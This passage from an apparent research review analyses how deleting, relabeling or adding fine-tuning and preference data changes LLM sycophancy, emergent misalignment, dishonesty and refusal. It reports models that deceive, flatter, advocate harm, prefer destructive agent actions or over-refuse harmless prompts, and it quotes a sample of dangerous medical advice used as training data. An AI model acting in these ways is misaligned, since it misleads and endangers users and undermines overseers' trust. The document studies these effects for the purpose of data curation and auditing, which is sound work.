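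The result also depends on how one measures sycophancy. The rates above come from objections that don't propose another answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left almost no room for an increase. Bhalla and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci and found that its results on a broader set of sycophancy tests hardly changed. The difference in tests is a more likely explanation than the choice of model, because Blank and colleagues saw sycophantic agreement more than double when they trained another version of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci.

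### Pruning and relabeling reward-model data

Reward models also learn from preference pairs, so researchers can run the same kind of test on them. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. They used influence functions to find the pairs that most hurt its accuracy, then retrained it without them. Deleting the worst 10% raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on all the data, but with 1,000 test pairs the improvement was not statistically significant.

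Deleting the most helpful pairs had a much larger effect. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, the reward model did no better than guessing. Removing the 30% chosen by influence functions, a more complex method, left its accuracy at about 56%. The two methods' rankings matched closely for the worst pairs but hardly at all for the best.

Contradictory labels could explain why losing 30% of the data was enough. Suppose 65 of every 100 pairs support the correct ranking and 35 contradict it. Deleting 30 of the supporting pairs leaves 35 on each side, so the remaining data favors neither ranking. In a dataset like this, the gap between the two sides matters more than the number of supporting pairs. These proportions are illustrative, but the paper cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy.

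Relabeling can have a large effect with fewer pairs. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for describing in plain language what a preference dataset rewards. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of the two responses in each pair. A language model then names each resulting feature, and the method estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred. Across seven datasets, these features captured 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

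On Chatbot Arena, refusal had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other produced unsafe content, and the user voted for the unsafe one. Annotators for another dataset, HH-RLHF, had the opposite preference. Developers often mix preference datasets, and mixing these two would train a model on contradictory preferences.

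Movva and colleagues then swapped the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly, and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Scores on other abilities, such as math and instruction following, did not change significantly.

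Changing these labels also moved the leaderboard ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112. Under the usual rating formula, a 112-point lead corresponds to about a 66% chance of winning a vote. Unlike the two votes that swapped the top models in the earlier study, these votes follow a consistent pattern, so they are unlikely to be misclicks.

User feedback can cause similar problems in a deployed product. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and later blamed the problem partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI described the effect of the ratings as a whole, so its account does not show whether a small share of them would have been enough to cause the problem.

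The reward-model result is the clearest evidence that changing a modest number of preference labels can reverse a safety-relevant tendency. But the researchers swapped the labels instead of deleting the pairs, and they tested the reward model, not a language model trained with it. Deleting the same 1,000 pairs would show how much of the improvement came from removing labels that favored unsafe responses and how much came from adding labels that favored refusal.

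## Broad misalignment from datasets of bad advice

Fine-tuning can also produce behavior that appears in none of the training examples. In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to advocate harm to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Rosser and Lee used it to check their selectors. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice in a range of subjects, such as car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice in the same subjects.

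Datasets of bad advice are useful for testing whether a few fine-tuning examples are responsible for a behavior. Researchers know which examples are bad, and because broad misalignment is rare before fine-tuning, almost all of it must come from the new data.

### Deleting a fifth of the advice

In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues reported removal experiments on three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education. Each had 5,900 training examples. Most runs started from the supervised version of OLMo 3 7B, which gave aligned answers to the test questions more than 95% of the time. After training on the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, meaning answers that scored below 3 on the judge's scale from 0 to 9.

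Paulo and colleagues then deleted 20% of the career examples (1,180), choosing them in several ways, and retrained 12 models for each.

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

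With 12 runs per group, differences of 5 and 10 points are probably real, assuming the rate varies by about 3 points between seeds. But a fall of 5 points is small for such a large deletion. The model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning on the advice.

Deleting the least influential examples changed the rate more, but in the wrong direction. All 1,180 of them were bad advice, so a developer could make the model worse by removing bad advice from the fine-tuning data.

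The examples suggest a reason. In one of the most influential, a paralegal asks whether learning the programming language Go would help them move into software. The assistant replies that Go is only for games and recommends COBOL or a certificate in typewriting. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses in the Scrum method, and the assistant recommends a free beginner course. The second answer is poor, but an ordinary assistant might have written it. Training on many answers like it may keep the model closer to its normal behavior, although nobody has tested this explanation.

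### Training on 5% or 1% of the advice

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether a small part of the advice was enough to produce the behavior. When they trained on a random 5% of the examples (295), the model became slightly more misaligned than with all 5,900. Choosing the 5% by influence raised the rate of misalignment to as much as 60% or lowered it to about 20%.

The 20% figure also measures the effect of removing data, because keeping the least influential 5% means deleting the other 95%. Even after that deletion, the fine-tuned model gave several times as many misaligned answers as the original model.

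The random samples are the best evidence that no small set of examples was necessary. A random 5% sample omits any given ten of the 5,900 examples about 60% of the time, so if the behavior depended on those ten, most such samples would fail to produce it. The same reasoning applies to a set of 59 examples, or 1% of the data, since a random 5% sample contains about three of them on average.

Training on 1% of the data produced little misalignment, but this may reflect the amount of training more than the choice of examples. With a batch size of 16, one pass through the 59 examples is only four updates. The learning rate normally takes ten updates to reach its full value, so if the schedule stayed the same, the model barely trained. Paulo and colleagues also repeated the 59 examples for about 100 passes, to roughly match the number of updates in a full run. The most influential 1% then produced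 most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any. The size of this gap varied between the three datasets.

To test whether the middle of the ranking also matters, Paulo and colleagues divided the whole ranking into ten equal parts and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the least influential tenth lowered the misalignment rate by 20 points and the most influential tenth raised it by 20. In between, the rate mostly rose with predicted influence, so the examples differ by degree rather than splitting into a few potent ones and many inert ones. WildGuard's scores also put the tenths in roughly the right order, but the misalignment rate usually rose less from one tenth to the next.

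Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns the bad advice itself. After training on the full dataset, the model gave bad advice in the subject it was trained on about 95% of the time. This fell to slightly under 80% when it was trained on only the least influential 20% of the data.

WildGuard did much better when half of the training data was good advice. Training on the 20% that it rated safest produced no misalignment, and neither did training on the 20% that EK-FAC ranked least influential. A random 20% of the same mixture still made the model misaligned.

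### Rankings that depend on the model

Paulo and colleagues repeated the 20% deletions on ten other models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. All ten became misaligned after training on the bad advice, and in each, deleting the most influential 20% of the data left less misalignment than deleting the least influential 20%.

A ranking usually worked best on the model that produced it. Influence scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B could all change OLMo's behavior, but generally by less than OLMo's own scores did. The researchers found the same pattern when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using scores from a model in the same family did not reliably solve this, and scores could transfer well from one model size to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

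A list of the worst examples for one model is therefore only a rough guide for another, so auditors should compute scores on the model they are auditing. Luo and colleagues had more success transferring their abstention rankings between models, but they used the rankings to choose answers to rewrite, not examples to delete.

### Half-benign datasets and sycophancy

In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published retraining experiments on four datasets that mixed ordinary answers with an equal number of bad ones. The bad halves contained biased political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to math problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 100 for the traits "evil" and sycophancy.

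Deleting the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait scores. Ranking by Concept Influence, which uses a probe as the target of the influence calculation, was more effective than ranking by ordinary influence functions.

The paper introduces its main results as using "the top-5 most influential data points from each dataset". These are most likely five model responses that served as queries for computing influence. According to the implementation details, Kowal and colleagues sampled responses from the fine-tuned model, ranked them by how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients of the top few. The phrase is therefore not evidence that deleting five training examples, or 5% of them, removed the trait.

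Kowal and colleagues also trained models on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of the data, which could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset did. For insecure code, they report that the score rose from roughly 1 to 10. They conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment. But half of the full dataset was benign, and a good selector's top 10% to 20% would be almost entirely bad, so some of the increase must come from removing the benign examples. Training on a random sample of the bad examples would show how much.

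The sycophancy results show that supervised examples can induce sycophancy even when they are about something else. In one example of bad medical advice, a user with diabetes asks about sometimes skipping insulin, and the assistant sympathizes and suggests "strategic insulin breaks". The assistant tells the user what they want to hear, so training on such answers could plausibly teach sycophancy as well as bad medical advice. For Qwen2.5-7B on all four datasets, Concept Influence and projection difference both lowered sycophancy more than ordinary influence functions did.

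In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect with DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts the belief shown in its reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct or severely flawed data and tested it in situations that invite sycophancy. After training on flawed data, it gave deceptive answers 35% of the time for code data, 33% for math and 26% for medicine, compared with 13%, 16% and 14% after training on correct data. The percentages imply that this part of the test has only about 43 prompts, so the medical gap is five answers.

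In another experiment, Hu and colleagues simulated users of a therapy chatbot, some of whom wanted approval for harmful choices such as returning to heavy drinking. They trained the model on the conversations that users rated highest. The rate on the sycophancy prompts was 23% with no such users, 28% when they made up a tenth of users, and 37% when they made up half. The increase from 23% to 28% is only two answers, so this is weak evidence that a small share of biased feedback makes a model sycophantic.

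Kowal and colleagues also tested a real dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations, of which about 2% to 3% is toxic. Training the base model Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they deleted 95% of the data and kept only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest, the instruction-following score was again 67 and the evil score was 0.8. This is encouraging for data curation, but part of the improvement probably came from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data.

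### Correcting the advice instead of deleting it

Gonçalo Paulo and Louis Jaburi co-wrote both attribution studies, so it helps that an independent researcher has run similar deletions. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with as many ordinary conversations. He then deleted a random part of the bad advice or replaced its answers with corrected ones. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers over three seeds, which was 28.5% with the original data.

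| Share of bad advice changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice reduced misalignment by only about 2 points. This makes sense if a few hundred examples are enough to cause misalignment, because 3,424 remained, a third of the data. Epifano got similar results for a 25% change on Gemma 4 12B and on financial advice, where correction again worked much better than deletion. He chose the examples at random, so these are not worst-case deletions, but they make it unlikely that the behavior depends on a small set of examples.

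Much of the benefit of correction came from the good advice it added. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate fell to 23.1%. Rewording the bad answers while keeping their content didn't help.

Epifano also tried to identify the most important examples with influence scores. The scores from the method he selected had a rank correlation of 0.87 with measured effects on the groups of examples used to develop it, but −0.05 on 20 new random groups. The test was hard because random groups contain similar amounts of bad advice, and narrow because 67 of the 71 misaligned answers that defined the target were responses to one question about gender roles. This result is a reason to distrust the scores' fine distinctions between typical groups, but it doesn't contradict Paulo and colleagues' results for the top and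 bottom of their ranking.

Although the behavior survives large deletions, further training can weaken it quickly. Epifano trained models that had already learned the bad advice on 1,712 corrected answers, and their misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. With the same number of updates on ordinary chat data, it fell to 14.9%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Whether a behavior survives deletion is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to train away.

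The signal may also be concentrated in certain words within each answer. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored every token in the same 6,849 answers by how much more likely it became after fine-tuning. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about a third of the total increase. They then trained small models on the full text but ignored the loss on the top 40% of tokens, or about 24 of the 60 in an average answer. Misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in a Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% in a Qwen model. Ignoring the loss on a random 40% of tokens produced no clear reduction.

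In Llama, words expressing unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly", were overrepresented among the top tokens, and medical terms were rare. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that overconfident advice tends to have more influence. If nearly every answer contains such words, deleting whole answers would still leave many of them in the data. But Masud and Parvez used only one seed per condition, and their mask removed the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, so it removed more of the training signal than the random mask did.

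### Dishonesty from a small share of bad data

In most of the experiments so far, at least half of the data was bad, but a developer is more likely to have a mostly clean dataset with a little bad data. Hu and colleagues tested this case by adding bad medical advice to 10,000 clean instruction examples, so a 1% share is about 100 examples. They measured honesty with three parts of the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The table shows the honesty scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better.

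| Bad medical advice added | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

The first row shows the model a developer would get by deleting all the bad advice. The model trained with 1% bad advice scored 12 points lower than that one on provided facts and 14 points lower on disinformation, with no change on statistics. The provided-facts scores imply about 274 prompts, so a 12-point difference is about three standard errors. That calculation leaves out variation between seeds, which can't be estimated from the table because it has only one score per mixture.

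The measured effect of bad data depends on whether a model is compared with the original or with one fine-tuned on clean data alone. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 47.8 on provided facts and 70.8 on statistics. Clean data alone raised the first score by 15 points and cut the second by more than 40. Hu and colleagues describe the effect of 1% bad data on Llama as a decline of 8%, but in their table, that model scores slightly above the original on provided facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report that 1% bad data lowered honesty by 25% relative to the original model and by more than 30% relative to the model trained on clean data alone.

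DeceptionBench gave less consistent results. Llama showed no clear increase in deception until 30% of the data was bad, and the increase had mostly disappeared at 50%. In Qwen2.5-7B, 2% bad data raised the deception rate from 18.9% to 22.8%, or about seven more answers out of 180. Neither model showed a systematic decline on tests of general knowledge, math and coding, so the change in honesty would probably go undetected in an ordinary capability check.

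Larger models seem to be vulnerable too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar experiment on four models, with 1% to 50% bad medical data. Dishonesty fell as the bad share shrank, but at 1% it was still about 30 points above the original model's level for Qwen3-235B and 24 points for Seed-OSS-36B. These figures include any effect of the clean data, which could be considerable given Hu and colleagues' results.

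Leaving out 1% of the data made a clear difference in the honesty results but not in the deletion experiments. These findings are compatible because the datasets differed. In Paulo and colleagues' datasets, every example was bad, so after any 1% deletion the other 99% could still teach the behavior, even though the examples differed in strength. In Hu and colleagues' mixture, only 100 examples were bad, and an audit with a budget of 1% could find them and raise the honesty score. Neither honesty study tested whether deleting just 10 of the 100 would help, but the modest further decline between 2% and 30% suggests that bad examples become redundant quickly.

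How much bad data it takes to produce misaligned answers also depends on the test. In Rosser and Lee's control experiment, one retrained model gave no misaligned answers even though nearly 3% of its remaining data was bad financial advice. But a low rate of misaligned answers on standard questions can be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, when the test used a system prompt about coding, models trained on a mixture of insecure code and benign data gave misaligned answers more often as the share of insecure code rose. A developer who deletes bad examples and retrains should therefore also test the model on prompts that resemble the deleted data.

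## Why some behaviors survive deletion and others do not

Several behaviors survived the deletion of a fifth or more of the fine-tuning data, but refusal weakened in the reduced OLMo 3 model when Rosser and Lee deleted 10% or 25%. A behavior may survive for one of three reasons. Many examples may teach the same thing, so that those left after a deletion are enough (redundancy). The model may already have had the behavior, and fine-tuning only brings it out (elicitation). Or the behavior may depend on a small set of examples that the method for choosing deletions missed (selector failure).

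All three predict that deleting a small chosen set will change little, so it takes other experiments to tell them apart.

| Experiment | Redundancy | Elicitation | Selector failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every example that teaches the behavior | Behavior disappears | Behavior remains | Behavior disappears |
| Train only on unrelated examples | Behavior absent | Behavior present | Behavior absent |
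| Train on a small random sample of the relevant examples | Behavior present | Behavior present | Behavior usually absent |
| Delete the same number with a better selector | Little change | Little change | Behavior weakens |

More than one explanation can apply to the same behavior. Broad misalignment requires some bad advice in the fine-tuning data, but a random sample of a few hundred pieces is enough, which suggests that the pieces are redundant. The model may also have picked up the behavior in pretraining.

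### A toy model of saturation

Suppose that k of the 10,000 examples in a dataset are refusals, and that the trained model's refusal rate is

r = 1 − exp(−k/50).

Each additional refusal example closes about 2% of the remaining gap to a 100% refusal rate. The first 50 examples raise the rate to 63%, and the next 50 raise it to 86%. By 500, the behavior is saturated: more examples make almost no difference. The table shows the effect of deleting some of those 500 examples.

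| Refusals deleted | Share of all data | Actual rate | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.995% | – |
| 100 | 1% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| 300 | 3% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| 400 | 4% | 86.5% | 99.96% |
| 450 | 4.5% | 63.2% | 99.95% |
| 500 | 5% | 0% | 99.95% |

Deleting 100 refusals has no detectable effect, but deleting 450 lowers the rate by 37 percentage points. For 450 deletions, the first-order estimate predicts a fall of 0.04 points, too small by a factor of 900, because it multiplies the number of deletions by the slope of the curve at k = 500, where the curve is almost flat. Adding a second-order term raises the predicted fall to only 0.22 points. Each example matters little while the others are present, as with the outliers that masked each other in a regression.

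Influence scores can therefore fail to predict a collapse when a behavior is saturated. In the toy model, they would still identify the right examples, because every refusal has a tiny effect and every other example has none. A developer who deleted 450 examples and retrained would see the collapse, but one who relied on the predicted change, or stopped at 1%, would not. In a real model, errors in the scores could easily hide effects this small, so saturation may also cause selectors to choose the wrong examples.

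Using the logarithm of the non-refusal rate, ln(1 − r), as the target would avoid the problem here. It equals −k/50, which is linear in k, so its first-order estimate is exact. Fine-tuned models won't follow such a neat formula, but a target that keeps changing after the rate has leveled off should still give a better warning.

The refusal rate is also a poor guide to how many examples the developer can lose without weakening the behavior. A set of 250 refusals gives a rate of 99.3%, and a larger set gives 99.995%. A test of 300 prompts could hardly distinguish the two, yet deleting 200 refusals would lower the rate to 63% for the smaller set and only to 99.8% for the larger one.

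*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a reason to expect redundancy among refusals of toxic prompts. When a model trains on a refusal to prompt x, the probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to the overlap between the two prompts' gradients. The paper measured these overlaps during fine-tuning and found that toxic prompts overlapped strongly with prompts that only look toxic. It attributes the spread of refusal between toxic prompts to the same kind of similarity. If training on one refusal teaches the model much of what it would learn from another, deleting either should have little effect.

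### How many safety examples are enough

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) has the best measured curve. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples plus up to 1,000 safety examples, which are mostly harmful requests with safe answers. The table gives their results for safety examples chosen at random. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the last column is the share of adversarially reworded requests that drew an unsafe answer.

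| Safety examples | Share of all data | Harm score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | – |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The attack success rate falls steeply as the number of examples rises to about 250, then levels off near 7%. Between 50 and 250 examples, the gap between the rate and 7% shrinks about as fast as it would in the toy model if the model's constant were a little over 100 instead of 50.

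Each model trained on its own mixture from the start, so the table also shows the effect of deletion. Deleting 500 of 1,000 safety examples at random, or 2.4% of all the data, would raise the rate of successful attacks by less than 2 percentage points. Deleting 900, or 4.3%, would raise it from 7% to 39%. The toy model shows the same kind of collapse after losing a similar share of its data.

The choice of examples matters most in the range where a small change in their number has a large effect. When Pham and colleagues chose only refusals and spread them evenly over categories of harm, 31.4% of attacks succeeded with 100 examples, compared with 38.7% when the examples were chosen at random. With 1,000 examples, the gap was less than 1 percentage point.

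A study that starts at 256 safety examples can miss the range where behavior changes fastest. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. When the safety answers contained both a refusal and an explanation, the models complied with at most 3% of harmful requests on two benchmarks with either 256 or 2,048 safety examples.

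The extra examples did change how the models responded to harmless requests. When the safety answers were bare refusals, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 48% of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts after 256 examples and 16% after 2,048. Compliance also fell in the other three models. Examples that are redundant for one behavior can still strongly affect another, so an audit that tests only harmful requests could wrongly suggest that the extra refusals have no effect.

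A reasoning model may need more safety examples. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and concluded that about 1,000 were enough. The kind of answer mattered at least as much as the number. Before this training, 63.3% of attacks succeeded on average. Training on 1,000 examples with a short piece of safety reasoning before the refusal cut that rate to 7.3%, but training on 1,000 refusals with no reasoning left it at 63.3%. On Qwen3-14B, however, refusals without reasoning cut the rate from 60% to 1.3%, so the number of examples needed depends on the model and the training recipe.

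Older estimates fall in a similar range. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) reported that safety data equal to 0.5% of the ordinary data was enough, or 100 examples for every 20,000. Their method trains the model away from examples of harmful answers. They estimated that an earlier method, which trained on safe answers, needed 3%, or 600 examples for every 20,000. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* puts the requirement for that earlier method at about 5%, or 1,000 examples.

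If the number of examples matters more than their share of the dataset, a behavior taught by 500 refusals can be lost by deleting a much smaller fraction of a large dataset than of a small one. Deleting 450 of those refusals removes 4.5% of a dataset of 10,000 examples but about 0.02% of the 1.94 million supervised examples from the Olmo project. None of these studies varied the amount of ordinary data while keeping the safety examples fixed, so it isn't clear how far this holds.

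### When the rest of the data pushes back

The toy model assumes, often wrongly, that the other 9,500 examples have no effect on refusal. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding, finance, health or legal advice, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. In finance, health and law, their graphs show moral alignment dropping noticeably only once more than 75% of the data was incorrect. In coding, the mixture did not affect moral alignment.

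With 75% incorrect data, the model trained on 4,500 bad examples and 1,500 good ones. Paulo and colleagues misaligned OLMo 3 with only a few hundred bad examples and no good ones. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that good examples can suppress a behavior that the bad ones would otherwise produce. In such a mixture, the most influential set may consist of good examples, which a search limited to bad ones would miss.

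Ouyang and colleagues describe the effects of smaller shares of incorrect data inconsistently. They write in the abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data badly damages performance but not moral alignment, call the effects on both insignificant in the results section, and report a dramatic drop in performance and safety in the conclusion. Their study is therefore better evidence about data that is mostly incorrect than about data with a small incorrect share. Other tests are also more sensitive. Hu and colleagues found that honesty scores had already fallen with 1% bad medical advice.

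### Evidence for elicitation

For several of the seven behaviors in the reduced OLMo 3 model, elicitation is the best explanation, because training on coding problems alone was enough to produce them. If fine-tuning brings out what the model learned in mid-training, it should bring out less in a model that skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee's results fit this prediction. Before mid-training, only 0.6% of the model's responses scored above zero as answers from an assistant, and starting its reasoning with "Okay" did not help. The gap between training on a narrow slice of the data and training on all of it was also larger for that model.

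Coding data could, however, carry a behavior in a form that readers can't see. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models that learned a preference for destructive actions from a teacher's examples, even after a keyword filter had removed the openly destructive ones. A language model read the remaining 1,200 examples and flagged one, a command to purge records. Retraining without it did not lower the students' average rate of destructive actions, which was 41.8% over three seeds, compared with 35.5% before. A single run can be misleading, since the rate with one seed rose from 8.8% to 27.8%.

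Redundancy looks like elicitation if most of the examples carry a faint trace of the behavior. To tell the two apart, one could train on coding answers written by people or by a model that lacks the behavior. If elicitation is the cause, the behavior should still appear.

Emergent misalignment seems to involve a more selective kind of elicitation. Paulo and colleagues describe the view that models learn a harmful persona in earlier training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens it because the persona makes such advice easier to predict. They compare this to how models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century reason as if they lived in that century. This would explain why almost any few hundred examples are enough. But correct versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment, so the bad content is necessary. Deleting nearly all of it should therefore prevent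 the misalignment, as it did in Rosser and Lee's control experiment.

Refusal in OLMo 3, by contrast, seems to have been learned from refusals in the fine-tuning data. Training on coding alone did not increase refusal, and the mid-trained model did not refuse when it continued a fine-tuned model's answer cut off just before the refusal. If so, redundancy among the refusal examples can protect the behavior only until a deletion removes most of them.

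In an update, Google DeepMind researchers report that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a version of Gemini that had only been through pretraining, and they caution that other model families may differ. The result makes it reasonable to look for the source of a behavior in the supervised data, but it doesn't show whether that data taught the behavior or brought out one already learned in pretraining.

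### When the selector is at fault

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of selector failure. They collected safety examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and used a safety classifier to remove the unsafe ones. The classifier accepted examples that rejected the harmful request but wavered over its harmless-looking framing, such as whether to adopt the persona the user had asked for. The share of these examples rose from 33% to 66% after filtering.

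The researchers then compared training sets of 250 examples. Excluding every other kind of risky reasoning did not make the trained model safer. Excluding the wavering examples as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. The classifier had judged whether each example was safe to read, which poorly predicted what a model would learn from it. Because the sets stayed the same size, better examples replaced the wavering ones and may account for some of the improvement.

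Selector failure can't explain every case. If random samples of 5% of the bad advice already reproduce broad misalignment, even a better selector would not find a small set on which it depends. The abstention results of Luo and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable questions, yet deleting 2.5% of the data had no consistent effect. Abstention may stop rising with more training examples well before it reaches 100%, the base models may already have abstained this often, or EK-FAC may have chosen the wrong examples to delete. A good next test would be to delete every training answer that abstains and retrain. If abstention stayed the same, elicitation would be the likely cause.

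### Small sets that do matter

Narrow behaviors are the most likely to disappear when a small part of the data is removed, because few other examples teach the same thing. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied side effects of the Tülu 3 data, which contains about 940,000 examples. Roughly 250 of them correct a false premise in a question about an invention, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model overgeneralized and also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

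The fewer of these corrections the researchers included, the fewer true facts the model denied, but every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Removing corrections therefore weakened the side effect and left the intended behavior intact. One likely reason is that other examples also supported the intended behavior. The corrections belonged to a set of about 11,000 examples that train the model to push back, and removing the whole set lowered its general tendency to contradict users.

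This result comes closest so far to showing that a behavior depends on a tiny share of the data, about 0.03%. Another 220 examples teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 created it, and the model sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too. Murray and colleagues traced this claim to those examples by comparing features of the text, which is weaker evidence than retraining the model without them would give.

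Refusal can also become tied to a single word. Kim and Kim's training data paired 256 harmful requests with explanations of the danger. They added a stock refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. The effect wasn't confined to the chosen word. Compliance barely changed for three of the four other words tested, but it fell by 18 points for "money". A broad refusal rate could fail to reveal such a dependence because few test prompts contain the word.

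### Why additions can do what deletions cannot

Deleting examples can remove only what they contributed. If a developer deletes every refusal, the model's refusal rate will depend on the pretrained model and the remaining data. Adding an example, by contrast, can push the model in a direction that none of the existing data did.

New examples push harder when they contradict a learned behavior, as with mislabeled pairs in DPO. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a request, and it refuses with probability 0.99. The gradient of the supervised loss pushes toward the training answer with a strength of one minus that answer's probability, so another refusal pushes with a strength of 0.01, and an example of compliance pushes the other way with a strength of 0.99. Late in training, leaving out a refusal therefore removes a push of 0.01, while replacing it with compliance also adds an opposing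 push 99 times as strong.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar change when they recomputed influence scores after replacing answers with abstentions. The prompts and the model stayed the same, but the examples previously predicted to lower abstention were now predicted to raise it. This helps explain why rewriting answers changed abstention and refusal so much more than deleting the same examples did.

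Adding data can also repair a behavior. Murray and colleagues reduced the false denials about inventions by adding questions about true inventions with correct answers, while keeping all the corrections.

Further training can weaken refusal even when the added data is harmless. Pham and colleagues start from earlier findings that ordinary instruction data can erode a finished model's safety training, and Cao and colleagues saw the same in many of their fine-tuned chat models. Other research has found that deliberately adding even a small amount of harmful data can weaken a model's refusals. A model could therefore keep refusing after any 1% of its original fine-tuning data is removed, but stop refusing after further training on a few new examples.

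## What fragility means for safety claims and data curation

Suppose an audit finds that deleting 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 78%. How much this matters depends on which of these claims the developer wants to make:

- This model refuses at least 80% of harmful requests.
- This recipe (the starting model, the fine-tuning data and the training settings) produces models that refuse at least 80% of harmful requests.
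- This kind of fine-tuning example causes models to refuse.

### How deletion tests bear on each claim

The audit doesn't affect the claim about the original model, because it involved training other models and left the original's weights unchanged. If the original refused 270 of 300 test prompts, it will still refuse at that rate, even if it learned to do so from ten examples.

In the microcredit trials, by contrast, the households are the evidence that loans affect profits, so a result that depends on one household rests on weak evidence. Fine-tuning examples cause a model's refusals, but the evidence for those refusals is the model's answers to the 300 test prompts. The econometric question is then whether dropping a few of those prompts would change the result. Lowering the refusal rate from 90% to 80% would require dropping 150 of the refused prompts, or half of the test. The claim about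 the model is therefore very robust in the econometric sense, although the test prompts may still be unlike what real users write.

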